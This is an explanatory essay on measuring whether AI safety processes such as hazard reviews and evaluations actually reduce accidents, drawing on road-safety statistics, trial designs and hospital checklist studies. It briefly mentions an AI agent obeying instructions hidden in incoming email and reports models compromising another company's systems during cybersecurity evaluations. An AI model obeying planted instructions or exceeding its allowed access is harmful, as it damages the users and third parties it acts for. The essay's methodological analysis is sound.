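# How to tell whether an AI safety process reduces accidents

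## What it means for a safety process to work

A safety process is the set of activities that an organisation carries out, while building and running a system, to prevent harm. Surgical teams read through a checklist before the first incision, airlines inspect aircraft between flights, and companies that write flight software review its requirements and test the code against them. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have similar processes. Organisations spend time and money on these processes because they expect fewer accidents. Researchers in medicine, workplace safety, aviation and software engineering have studied for decades whether such processes reduce accidents, but in AI this research has barely begun. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, it is too early to assess in detail how the new laws on AI risk management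 will affect actual risk.

### What AI safety processes consist of in 2026

Before releasing a model, developers run evaluations, which are standardised tests of what the model can do, including whether it has skills that would help a cyberattacker. They also organise red-teaming, in which people search for weaknesses and ways to misuse the model. They compare the results with risk thresholds, which are limits that trigger a response set in advance if a model crosses them. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's policy is to halt development at that level until safeguards meet a matching standard.

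Many developers set out their approach in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Some are also working towards safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described them as an aspiration. Developers often release a system in stages, starting with a limited group, and continue monitoring and incident reporting afterwards.

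The safety process now starts earlier. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, warned that progress had outpaced several risk-management practices and that risks were now emerging during development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) accordingly covers research and internal use of models as well as public release.

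Outsiders also have a growing role. California's law SB 53 leaves companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and lets government bodies verify their claims (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). At the federal level, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later. The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep all of its promises on time without anyone learning whether its models cause less harm.

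### Accidents, rates and comparisons

An accident is an unintended event in which harm occurs, such as a car knocking down a cyclist. An incident is any recorded safety-relevant event, whether or not harm occurred, so it includes near misses, such as a driver braking just short of a cyclist. *RiskLens* (2026) notes that the public AI Incident Database holds reports of both actual harms and near harms. The database's total is therefore not a count of accidents.

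An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by exposure, the amount of activity in which an accident could have happened, such as miles driven. A taxi driver with two collisions in 100,000 miles has a lower accident rate than an occasional driver with one in 2,000. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index for 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and treats the rise as a sign that deployment is growing faster than assurance. That may be right, but people also used AI far more over those years. Without a figure for the growth in use, we can't tell from these counts whether the accident rate rose, held steady or fell.

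Brindle, an invented company, sells small firms an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) that answers email, files documents and pays invoices. Brindle counts a payment to a fraudster or the loss of a client's records as an accident. In one year the agent has 40 accidents in 2 million tasks. Brindle then adopts a pre-release hazard review. The written rule requires a group of staff to list the ways a new version could cause harm, estimate how likely and how severe each would be, decide which are unacceptable, and hold the release until engineers have dealt with those. These steps follow the usual stages of risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists them as planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The next year the agent has 60 accidents in 6 million tasks. The number of accidents has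 risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 20 per million tasks to 10.

Did the review halve the rate? The answer depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same organisation or system without the process. A person who takes a herbal remedy for a cold and feels well a week later faces the same puzzle, because most colds pass anyway. Brindle's newer model may simply be better at reading invoices. Write R₁ for the accident rate with the process, and R₀ for the rate the same company would have had over the same period without it. Then

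effect of the process = R₀ − R₁.

If R₀, the accident rate without the review, was 20 per million tasks, the review prevented 10 accidents per million tasks, or 60 over the year. If R₀ was 10, the review prevented none. Brindle can get R₁, the rate with the review, from its records, but not R₀.

Brindle might instead look at a rival that holds no reviews, but confounders could distort the comparison. A confounder is a third factor that affects both who adopts a process and how many accidents they have. For example, homes with smoke alarms may have fewer fires partly because cautious people buy alarms and also blow out their candles. A common defence of aviation software standards is that the industry follows them and has a good safety record. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a report on a 2014 workshop about how to assess such standards, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway object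 that developers' care and attention could produce both the conformance and the safety.

Accidents can also be too rare to count in any useful time. Organisations then use a surrogate, which is something easier to measure, in place of accidents. A driving-test result is a surrogate for a new driver's later crashes. Brindle might use the number of hazards that each review finds, or the agent's score on a set of forged invoices. A surrogate is useful if changes in it go along with changes in the accident rate, which somebody has to establish.

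### A safe product and an effective process

In these terms, a product is safe when R₁ is low, and a process is effective when R₀ is well above R₁. Either can be true without the other. Graydon and Holloway report that several participants in the 2014 workshop thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without their standards. If so, those teams' products are safe, but the standards contribute little to that safety. This was an informed opinion, but nobody had compared such teams' software with and without the standards.

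Conversely, suppose Brindle's review cuts the annual chance of a major data leak from one in ten to one in fifty. A leak could still happen in the first year. If the board scrapped the review for that reason alone, it would lose a four-fifths reduction in risk.

R₀ − R₁ can also be negative, because some safety activities create risks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an accident in which the company's models, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. Any estimate of how much evaluations reduce harm has to subtract the harm from accidents like this.

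### Four meanings of "works"

Standards seldom state their aims in a testable form. ISO 26262, a standard for electronics in road vehicles, offers guidance to "help avoid" certain risks, and Graydon and Holloway ask what "help avoid" means. They list four things people might mean when they call a standard effective. They were writing about software standards, but the four meanings apply to a hazard review with little change.

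**Bounding uncertainty.** A standard may work by reducing and limiting the uncertainty in a claim about a system. Each requirement acts as a filter for faults, and one may catch what another misses. Brindle's review works in this sense if it gives managers good grounds for a definite level of confidence that the agent will not, say, pay an unverified account. Graydon and Holloway consider this meaning the most relevant to deployment decisions, but think too little is known to say whether any standard meets it.

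In *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, McDermid (2014) proposes studying whether the stricter levels of a standard remove more uncertainty than the laxer ones, first by expert review, then in artificial experiments and finally with company data. He considers it infeasible to demonstrate a correlation between standards and accidents, because engineers' skill, management, tools and resources all affect the result. Brindle could give one version of its agent a light review and then a full one, and have experts list the doubts that remain after each. This would answer McDermid's question but not whether the full review reduces accidents, because experts may have fewer doubts about an agent that still makes bad payments.

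**Catching specific mistakes.** Suppose 15 of Brindle's 40 accidents happened because the agent obeyed instructions hidden in an incoming email. The review works, in this narrower sense, if engineers now introduce this flaw less often or catch it more often before release. Brindle can check this fairly easily, but lessons from old accidents may not apply to new systems. Graydon and Holloway give the example of a rule against most backward jumps in a program. The rule may have prevented errors in assembly language (code written close to the machine's own instructions), but it doesn't apply to software in most high-level languages. Similarly, if Brindle's next agent can telephone suppliers, it may fail in ways that no old accident would suggest.

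**Promoting competence.** Engineers who know they will face a review may learn about payment fraud and design against it from the start. A demanding rule may also keep out firms that lack the skill to follow it. The learning could happen even if nobody checked compliance, and it makes one of Brindle's surrogates, the number of hazards found per review, hard to interpret. A drop could mean that the engineers have improved or that the reviewers have stopped trying.

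A safety process can work by giving certifiers leverage. If Brindle's customers insist on a certificate, an auditor who can withhold it can demand changes, such as a human signature on large payments. Even a vaguely worded review requirement might then do a lot of good, provided the auditor can tell a safe design from an unsafe one and has the power to refuse certification. That power is often missing in AI. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British arrangements, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims and of powers to restrict or halt deployment.

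Under any of these meanings, showing that software is correct is different from showing that it is safe. The requirements in DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, are aimed at showing that software meets its specification, while other documents cover the safety analysis behind that specification. Brindle's agent could pass that test and still be dangerous if its specification required it to pay every invoice under £500 without asking. Cost also matters. If a study showed that the full review was better than the light one but not by how much, Brindle still wouldn't know whether the difference was worth the money.

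### The text, the practice and the recipe

An evaluator also has to settle what exactly to evaluate, and Graydon and Holloway distinguish three targets.

The standard as written is the easiest to study. Anyone with a copy of Brindle's rule can check it for vague wording or missing types of hazard. Companies' published policies can be checked the same way. One example is OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), which explains how the company's practices align with Californian and European requirements. But a text may be a poor guide to practice. One manager might take "dealt with" in Brindle's rule to mean that the hazard was repaired, while another might take it to mean that someone signed to accept the risk.

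To study the standard as applied, researchers examine minutes, bug reports and accident records from many releases. The results reflect all the ways people interpreted the rule and all the ways it affected safety. But companies may refuse to share these records for fear of competitors or lawsuits. Differences in how people apply the standard also make the data noisy, and findings from the email agent may not apply to the telephone agent.

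The recipe is the combination of methods an organisation uses to meet the standard. Brindle might hold a two-day workshop with a fraud specialist, test the agent on 500 forged invoices and track every repair to completion. A competitor could meet the same standard by sending round a questionnaire. Findings about Brindle's recipe would be useful to anyone who copies it, whatever standard they work under, but they would not show how much the results depend on Brindle's circumstances. If Brindle's staff are more careful because an outside auditor will review their work, the same recipe may work less well at a company that checks itself.

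### From a written rule to fewer accidents

Brindle's review can reduce accidents through the faults it uncovers only if the written rule leads people to carry out the review, the review finds faults, engineers fix them, and the fixes make accidents rarer. Brindle can collect evidence for each step, but evidence for one step doesn't establish the rest.

| Point in the chain | Evidence Brindle might have | What could still go wrong |
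|---|---|---|
| Written rule | The policy document | Staff skip the review, or fill in the forms afterwards |
| Activity | Minutes of each review | Reviewers overlook serious faults |
| Faults found | A list of 45 faults | Managers accept the risk, or a repair fails |
| Faults fixed | Tests in which 36 of the faults no longer appear | Other faults cause most of the accidents |
| Fewer accidents | A lower accident rate | The rate would have fallen without the review |

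The chain sometimes breaks near the top. In *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards*, Fusani and Lami (2014) draw on years of assessing software organisations in several countries. They describe engineers who were burdened with paperwork and issued documents late, "to show to inspectors", instead of using them in the work. They also warn that certification can give false confidence that a system is fit for use. Confidentiality agreements kept them from giving details, so their account is good evidence that such breaks happen, but not of how often.

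Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish safety activities ("safety work") from the prevention of injury ("the safety of work"). They argue that organisations tolerate the gap between the two because prevention is extremely hard to measure, so evidence of the activities takes its place. Organisations also need the activities to convince stakeholders that they are doing enough. If Rae and Provan are right, a review could continue at Brindle for decades without preventing anything, so its long history would not be evidence that it works.

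The list of faults depends heavily on who looked for them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, red-teaming results vary with the team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available to the model, and bugs often go undetected. A short list may therefore mean that the agent is safe or that the search was weak.

The step from repairs to fewer accidents is the easiest to take for granted, but it needs its own evidence because the same number of repairs can reduce accidents by very different amounts. Suppose that without the review, Brindle's releases would have contained 100 faults, which together would have caused 20 accidents per million tasks. Staff hold a genuine review for the releases that contain 90 of the faults, find half of those, and fix four in five of what they find, or 36 faults. If all 100 faults were equally dangerous and the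 repairs introduced no new ones, the rate would fall by 36 per cent, to 12.8. Now suppose that four faults, none of them among the 36, cause 18 of the 20 accidents, and that the other 96 share the remaining two equally. The same 36 repairs would then lower the rate only to about 19.3. If the 36 repairs had included those four faults, the rate would have fallen below 2.

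## Ways to estimate what would have happened without the process

Every way of estimating R₀, the accident rate Brindle would have had without the review, uses another rate as a stand-in. This might be a rival's rate, Brindle's own rate last year, or the rate of teams randomly assigned to get no review. The designs below are ordered from the least to the most trustworthy stand-in.

### Adopters against non-adopters

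The simplest study compares organisations that have a process with organisations that lack it, over the same period. If companies with hazard reviews average 10 accidents per million tasks and companies without them average 25, the estimate of R₀ is 25, and the reviews are estimated to prevent 15 accidents per million tasks. This is correct only if both groups would have had the same accident rate without reviews.

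Organisations that adopt a safety process are seldom comparable to those that don't, because organisations choose whether to adopt. This can bias a comparison in either direction. Careful companies may adopt more readily, which makes a useless process look good. But companies also adopt processes in response to trouble, which can make a good process look harmful. *Choosing an analytic approach* (Stone, Schuler and colleagues, 2025), a guide to evaluating American state policies, notes that states with many overdose deaths may be more likely to pass laws against them. *Reliability of Safety Management Methods* (Srinivasan, Gross and Bahar, 2016), written for the US Federal Highway Administration, gives an example from road signs. If engineers put chevrons on the bends with the worst roadside hazards, a comparison with other bends could suggest that chevrons make cars run off the road.

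Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as company size, but not for those nobody recorded, such as how careful a company is. Companies also keep records differently. Graydon and Holloway point out that one organisation may log every defect it identifies while another logs only those it finds after an early stage of testing. A company with a review could look more dangerous than its rivals because it keeps better records.

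### Before and after

A before-and-after study compares an organisation with its own past, which removes constant differences between organisations, such as the type of customer. For Brindle, this means using last year's 20 accidents per million tasks as R₀ and crediting the review with the whole fall to 10. This assumes that nothing else that affects accidents changed.

Accident numbers often follow a background trend, rising or falling for reasons unrelated to the safety process. Transport Scotland acknowledged this problem in its annual bulletin on more than 400 speed-camera sites. The bulletin compared collisions in a three-year period before installation with those in the latest three years, without adjusting for the trend. Fatal and serious collisions across Scotland were falling by about 4 per cent a year. At that rate, a site would have about 18 per cent fewer after five years even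 without a camera. With enough earlier data, researchers can project the old trend forward and compare the new figures with the projection. This method, called interrupted time series, assumes that the old trend would have continued.

Dividing accidents by exposure does not fully correct for growth either, because accidents may not rise in proportion to activity. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a hypothetical road on which traffic doubles from 5,000 to 10,000 vehicles a day and crashes rise from 9 to 12. Crashes per vehicle fall by a third, although nobody has improved the road. Brindle's tasks tripled in the year it adopted the review. If most of the new tasks were routine bills from known suppliers, the accident rate would have fallen even without the review.

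Organisations also tend to make several changes at once. If Brindle introduced its review in the same month as a newer model and a new fraud filter, a before-and-after study can only estimate the effect of all three together.

### Regression to the mean

The timing of adoption creates a further problem, because organisations often adopt a safety process after an unusually bad year. Suppose 200 warehouses are all equally safe, and each averages one accident a year. If accidents occur independently, the yearly counts follow a Poisson distribution, and the probability that a given warehouse has three or more is

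1 − e⁻¹(1 + 1 + ½) ≈ 0.08.

In a typical year, about 16 of the 200 warehouses have three or more accidents. These 16 average 3.3 each, or about 53 in total. Their alarmed managers adopt a process that does nothing. The following year, these warehouses go back to averaging one accident each, or 16 in total, and the managers see a fall of about 70 per cent.

This is regression to the mean. An unusually bad period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, even when the underlying risk hasn't changed. Srinivasan and colleagues showed this by simulating ten years of crashes at 500 sites that each averaged one crash a year. They then picked the 50 sites with the most crashes in year five. Those sites had 338 crashes in the first five years and 237 in the last five, a fall of 30 per cent, although nothing had been done to make them safer. The fall was smaller than in the warehouse example because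 the first five years included four ordinary years as well as the bad one. When they picked the 100 sites with the fewest crashes in year five, crashes at those sites later rose by 29 per cent.

Regression to the mean can have a large effect. An evaluation of Britain's National Safety Camera Programme first put the reduction in fatal and serious collisions at 50 per cent. Allowing for regression to the mean reduced the figure to 20 per cent, according to TransportXtra's *If we want safer roads we need higher standards in casualty data*. The corrected analysis covered only a small and possibly unrepresentative subset of the camera sites.

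### The empirical Bayes correction

Road-safety researchers usually correct for regression to the mean with a method called empirical Bayes. Hauer (1990), in *Empirical Bayes Approach to the Estimation of "Unsafety"*, explains that there are two clues to how dangerous a site is: its own accident record, and the record of similar sites, which he calls the reference population. The method takes a weighted average of the two:

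expected accidents = αM + (1 − α)x, where α = M / (M + V).

Here x is the site's own count, M is the average for similar sites, and V is the variance of the sites' long-run averages, which measures how much the sites differ in risk. If they all have the same risk, V is 0 and α is 1. The site's own count then differs from M only by chance, so it gets no weight. Each site's own count gets more weight when the sites differ more in risk.

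V can be estimated from the counts, even though the long-run averages can't be observed. Counts vary partly through luck and partly through real differences between sites. In a Poisson distribution the variance due to luck equals the mean, so V is roughly the variance of the counts minus M. For the 200 warehouses, the variance of the counts is about 1 and M is 1, so V is about 0 and α is about 1. The predicted total for the 16 warehouses is therefore 16 accidents, one at each, instead of the 53 they had in their bad year. They then have 16, so the estimated effect of the process is zero, which is correct.

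Now suppose the warehouses do differ in risk and the variance of the counts is 1.5. Then V is 0.5 and α is two-thirds. A warehouse that had three accidents gets an estimate of ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 3, or about 1.67. If it adopts a process and has one accident the next year, the fall is 67 per cent measured from the three accidents but 40 per cent measured from the estimate.

Hauer gives the example of a railway level crossing that had two accidents in five years. Similar crossings averaged 0.12 accidents over five years, and he gave that average a weight (α) of 0.81, so his estimate for the crossing was only 0.48.

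This gives the expected number of accidents before the process. Hauer then estimates how that number would have changed by the later period. For a road junction where engineers had altered the traffic signals, he estimated 0.309 accidents a year before the change. Traffic then grew, which would have raised the figure to 0.398, the number to compare with the accidents after the change. No accidents occurred in the following year, but Hauer would not draw a conclusion from one junction and recommends pooling many such comparisons.

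In the simulation by Srinivasan and colleagues, empirical Bayes gave a fall of about 1 per cent instead of the false 30 per cent. They also applied both empirical Bayes and a simple before-and-after comparison of crash rates to real road projects. The simple method gave the larger reduction in 23 of 31 estimates. For injury crashes on freeways with new reflective markings, it gave a reduction of 37 per cent, while empirical Bayes gave 12 per cent. The true effects in these projects are unknown, but regression to the mean would make the simple method give larger reductions than empirical Bayes.

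The correction depends on the choice of reference population. Hauer illustrates this with a driver in Ontario, Mr Smith. The average Ontario driver had 0.061 accidents in 1984, the average 22-year-old had 0.084, and the average 22-year-old man had 0.115. Smith's expected number of accidents almost doubles once the analyst accounts for his age and sex, and it would change again if the province recorded whether drivers were married.

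Correcting for regression to the mean also requires knowing which bad years led people to adopt the process. TransportXtra's *DfT endorses new method to measure speed camera impacts* reports that a researcher named Allsop revised his assumption about which years authorities had used to choose speed camera sites in nine areas of Britain. His estimate of the reduction in fatal and serious collisions then fell from 27 per cent to 22. He accepted that some of the remaining reduction might still be due to regression to the mean.

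### Before and after with a comparison group

A comparison group can remove a background trend that affects everyone. In a difference-in-differences study, researchers measure how much the adopters' accident rate changed and subtract the change among similar organisations that did not adopt. Suppose a group of Brindle's rivals held no reviews in either year:

| Accidents per million tasks | Year before | Year after | Change |
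|---|---|---|---|
| Brindle | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| Rivals | 30 | 24 | −6 |
| Difference | | | −4 |

The rivals' accident rate fell by 6 without a review, so the study assumes that Brindle's would have too. On that assumption, R₀ is 14 and the review prevented 4 accidents per million tasks, or 24 over the year. The estimate requires parallel trends, meaning that without the review Brindle's rate would have changed as much as its rivals' did. Their starting rates can differ.

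The answer also depends on whether "as much" means by the same amount or by the same proportion. If Brindle's rate would have fallen by a fifth, as the rivals' did, R₀ is 16 and the review prevented 36 accidents instead of 24. Researchers can check whether the rates moved together in earlier years, but Stone and colleagues stress that this cannot prove the rates would have kept doing so.

*Guide to recent advances in difference-in-differences methodology for population health studies* (Sutton, Francetic and colleagues, 2026) lists other assumptions, including no anticipation and no spillover. Anticipation would occur if Brindle's engineers started fixing hazards as soon as managers announced the review. That would lower the "before" rate, so the review would seem to achieve less.

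Spillover occurs when one organisation's process affects accidents at another. Suppose the rivals copied parts of Brindle's review, and this accounted for 2 points of their 6-point improvement. Without the copying they would have improved by only 4, so the true R₀ for Brindle is 16, and the review prevented 6 accidents per million tasks rather than the estimated 4. Rivals are more likely to copy a more useful process, and copying makes its estimated effect too small.

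A comparison group does not remove the bias from regression to the mean, and can increase it. In the warehouse example, the 184 warehouses that did not adopt the process averaged 0.8 accidents in the first year, because the unlucky warehouses were all in the other group. The non-adopters' average rose to 1 the next year. Comparing the groups adds this 0.2 rise to the useless process's apparent effect, which goes from 2.3 accidents prevented per warehouse in the simple before-and-after study to 2.5.

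Comparisons can also mislead when organisations adopt a process at different times. Suppose the accident rate would stay at 20 per million tasks without the process, and the process lowers it by 2 in its first year and by 10 in its second. Company A adopts in year two, so its rates over three years are 20, 18 and 10. Company B adopts in year three, so its rates are 20, 20 and 18. Between years two and three, A's rate falls by 8 and B's by 2. An analyst who uses A as the comparison for B would conclude that the process added 6 accidents per million tasks at B, although it actually lowered B's rate by 2. Sutton and colleagues explain that some common statistical models make such comparisons without the analyst noticing. Newer methods avoid this by comparing each adopter only with organisations that have not yet adopted or never do.

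### Staggered rollout in random order

In all these designs the organisations decide when to adopt. In a stepped wedge trial, chance decides. Every group starts without the process, and groups switch to it one after another in an order drawn by lot. Campbell, Hemming and Taljaard (2019), in *The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial*, describe a trial with ten groups that switched in five steps. Suppose Brindle has grown to ten product teams, each with its own agent, and draws lots to place them in five pairs:

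| Teams | Jan–Feb | Mar–Apr | May–Jun | Jul–Aug | Sep–Oct | Nov–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | None | Review | Review | Review | Review | Review |
| Pair B | None | None | Review | Review | Review | Review |
| Pair C | None | None | None | Review | Review | Review |
| Pair D | None | None | None | None | Review | Review |
| Pair E | None | None | None | None | None | Review |

Comparing teams within one column preserves the benefit of drawing lots. In May and June, A and B hold reviews while C, D and E do not, and no team was chosen for being careful or having had a bad year. If every team moves to a better model in May, the change affects both sides of the comparison. Comparing each pair with its own past is riskier. Because every team goes from having no review in January to having one in December, any general improvement over the year could look like an effect of the review.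 Campbell and colleagues consider this confounding with time perhaps the design's most important limitation, and say the analysis must always adjust for it.

*Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (Athey and Imbens, 2018) proves that when adoption dates are random, the standard difference-in-differences calculation gives an unbiased estimate of a particular weighted average of the effects. Researchers then don't have to assume that early and late adopters would have followed parallel trends.

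The design can still fail if the review takes six months to change how engineers work, because pair E's two months of data will show little of the benefit. It can also fail if waiting teams pick up ideas from teams that have started, or if participants drop out. In a trial of exercise training at 15 dialysis clinics, researchers measured only 113 of the 171 patients at all five time points.

A stepped wedge trial may appeal to managers who feel certain that a process works, because every team eventually gets it. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* argues that making some groups wait is ethically unjustified if there is no real doubt about the benefit and the main purpose is to measure it. But when an organisation has to phase in a process anyway, the design gives better evidence than most non-randomised evaluations, and drawing lots for the order takes little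 effort.

### Full randomisation

In a fully randomised trial, Brindle would draw lots once, give the review to five teams and withhold it from the other five for the whole year. The rate among the five teams without the review is the estimate of R₀. Background trends, regression to the mean and unmeasured differences between teams affect both groups alike on average. Both groups are compared over the same period, so the trial avoids the stepped wedge's confounding with time. *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* describes the stepped wedge as more statistically powerful in general but at greater risk of bias.

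Randomising whole teams instead of individual engineers limits spillover, because colleagues who talk every day would pass on what they learned. *Design, implementation, and inferential issues associated with clinical trials* gives the same reason for randomising groups of patients. But it also makes the sample smaller. Ten teams that each handle a million tasks count as only ten units, because one careless team leader can affect every task in a team.

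Drawing lots balances the groups only on average. If two of four companies are careless and researchers assign two of the four to a process by lot, both careless companies have a one-in-three chance of ending up in the same group. Researchers can reduce this risk by pairing companies with similar accident records and drawing lots within each pair.

Even perfect randomisation doesn't correct errors in how accidents are counted. If the review teaches staff to recognise accidents, the reviewed teams may report more accidents even if they have fewer. Brindle would need someone to count accidents the same way for all ten teams, without knowing which teams held reviews.

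### Which designs are open to AI

Comparisons between AI developers have most of these problems at once. Stone and colleagues treat even the 50 American states as a small sample, and far fewer companies train the most capable models. Those companies also tend to adopt similar processes at similar times. The six that promised monitoring teams and external auditors in 2026 all have the same deadline for announcing their technical controls. If they all start together, none of them can serve as the comparison group, and researchers can only compare the companies before and after the change. But developers replace their models every few months, so the before and after figures would usually describe different models. Companies also publish their safety frameworks, so a rival can easily copy one.

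If only one developer adopted a process, researchers could try a synthetic control, a weighted average of other companies' accident rates that matches the adopter's past rate. For example, if Brindle had 20 accidents per million tasks and two rivals had 10 and 30, the equally weighted average of the rivals' rates would match Brindle's. A match in a single year could be luck, so the average would have to track Brindle's rate over a long period before it adopted the process, and few AI products stay the same for that long.

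A comparison within a company can include more units than a comparison between companies. Product teams are suitable units for testing a process that each team carries out itself, such as a hazard review. The teams' agents should all move to a new model at the same time, so that the effect of the new model isn't mistaken for the effect of the review.

Deployments (separate installations of a system for different customers) are far more numerous. Brindle could randomly choose half of 3,000 client firms and require a human signature on their large payments. Spillover could mislead here too. If fraudsters blocked at the protected firms turned to the others, accidents at those firms would rise and the signature requirement would look more effective than it was. A pre-release review is harder to test this way because Brindle would have to leave half its clients with an unreviewed agent. Comparing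 a full review with a light one would be easier, but it would measure only the effect of the extra work.

When a safety process is a step in training, a developer can train several copies of a small model with the step and several without it, then compare them (a form of ablation). Training many copies of the largest models would cost far too much, so the developer has to assume that the result carries over to them.

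Some processes apply to a whole company, such as a rule that the board halts development when a model crosses a risk threshold. No team or deployment is exempt, so evaluators have to compare companies with each other or compare accidents before and after the rule. A government phasing in such a rule could randomize the order in which companies have to comply, as in a stepped-wedge trial. With only six companies, however, one unusually careless developer could still determine the result.

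## What trials of hospital checklists found

Thousands of hospitals do similar work and record when patients die. This has let medical researchers test one kind of safety process, the checklist, using everything from simple before-and-after studies to randomised trials. Early studies without comparison groups reported large benefits, but three of the largest later studies found little or no benefit.

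### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its surgical safety checklist in 2008. The surgical team goes through its 19 items in three pauses, before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, they confirm the patient's identity aloud and count the sponges. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (De Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016), a review of 25 studies, describes two ways the checklist could work. An item can prevent a specific harm, as when a reminder to give antibiotics prevents an infection. The pauses may also improve communication, which could reduce errors the checklist doesn't cover.

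Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, compared patients before and after hospitals in eight cities, including Toronto, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania, adopted the checklist. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5 per cent of 3,733 patients to 0.8 per cent of 3,955, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11 per cent to 7 per cent. According to de Jager and colleagues, only three of the eight hospitals had a fall in complications too large to be readily explained by chance. In Manila, surgical wound infections fell from 20.5 per cent of patients to 3.6 per cent.

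The study had no comparison group, but hospitals adopted the checklist quickly. Atul Gawande, the study's senior author, said, "There should be no time wasted in introducing these checklists". Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009) reported that four countries already had national programmes.

A much larger study followed when Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before they adopted a checklist and the three months after, covering more than 200,000 procedures. The rate of death in hospital or within 30 days of surgery went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, and the rate of complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.

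Urbach and colleagues reported an odds ratio for death of 0.91, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.03. An odds ratio is the odds of an event after a change divided by the odds before it. For rare events it is almost the same as the ratio of the two risks, so 0.91 means about 9 per cent fewer deaths. The interval covers the effects that fit the data reasonably well, from a 20 per cent fall in deaths to a 3 per cent rise. For the 106,370 procedures after adoption, that means between about 150 fewer deaths and about 20 more. Haynes and colleagues reported a fall equivalent to an odds ratio of about 0.53, which is far outside this interval.

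The Ontario result therefore rules out a halving of deaths, at least as far as chance is concerned, but not a modest benefit. Detecting a modest benefit takes an enormous study. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in risk from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers need roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients in each group. For a fall from 1.5 per cent to 0.8, n is about 3,600. For a fall from 0.71 per cent to 0.65, it is about 294,000, nearly three times as many as Urbach and colleagues had.

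Chance alone can easily make a checklist look successful at a single hospital. Six of the 101 Ontario hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist, and three had significantly more. At the 5 per cent level, about five would show a significant change in either direction even if the checklist had no effect. If only the six improved hospitals had published their results, readers would have seen only successes.

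### Randomised trials and reviews

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a stepped wedge trial in two Norwegian hospitals, which introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties in random order. Complications fell from 19.9 per cent of operations to 11.5 per cent. Deaths fell from 1.6 per cent to 1.0 per cent, but the trial covered only about 4,500 operations, too few to rule out chance as the reason for that fall.

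De Jager and colleagues point out that Haugen and colleagues left out about a quarter of the operations in the checklist periods because the teams had not complied. This would make the checklist look better than it was if teams skipped it in the most rushed or complicated operations, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result. If the omitted operations had complications at the pre-checklist rate of 19.9 per cent, the overall rate would have been about 14 per cent, still a fall of nearly a third. More than 40 per cent of them would need to have had complications to cancel the improvement. The trial is fairly good evidence that the checklist reduced complications in these two hospitals, although only five specialties were randomised and the mix of operations differed between the periods.

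The only other randomised trial in the review took place at one hospital in India, where Chaudhary and colleagues assigned 700 patients to treatment with or without the checklist. In the checklist group, 5.7 per cent of patients died, compared with 10 per cent in the other group. The same staff treated both groups and may have carried habits from one to the other, which would make the measured effect too small.

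Of the 25 studies de Jager and colleagues reviewed, 20 measured complications, which fell significantly in ten and rose in one. Eighteen measured deaths, which fell significantly in four and rose in one. Only four of the 25 studies had a comparison group over the same period. Some studies also reported implausibly large falls in complications, of up to 67 per cent, when by one estimate only about half of surgical complications are preventable.

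De Jager and colleagues declined to combine such different studies into one estimate, but others have done so. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, assessed three meta-analyses, which statistically pool the results of many studies. All three estimated that checklists reduced deaths by about a quarter, but González Mariño rated confidence in them as "critically low" because of flaws in their methods, including how they combined results and assessed publication bias (the tendency for favourable results to be published more often). Most of the underlying studies were also observational. Pooling reduces the error due to chance, but if the results of every study include a background trend mistaken for an effect, the pooled estimate will too.

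Qaiser, Noman and colleagues (2024) reported a more favourable result in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, with deaths falling in 12 of 13 studies. In a count like this, a fall from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent is equal to a halving, so the result supports the view that the checklist does some good but gives little indication of how much.

### Central-line infections in Michigan and England

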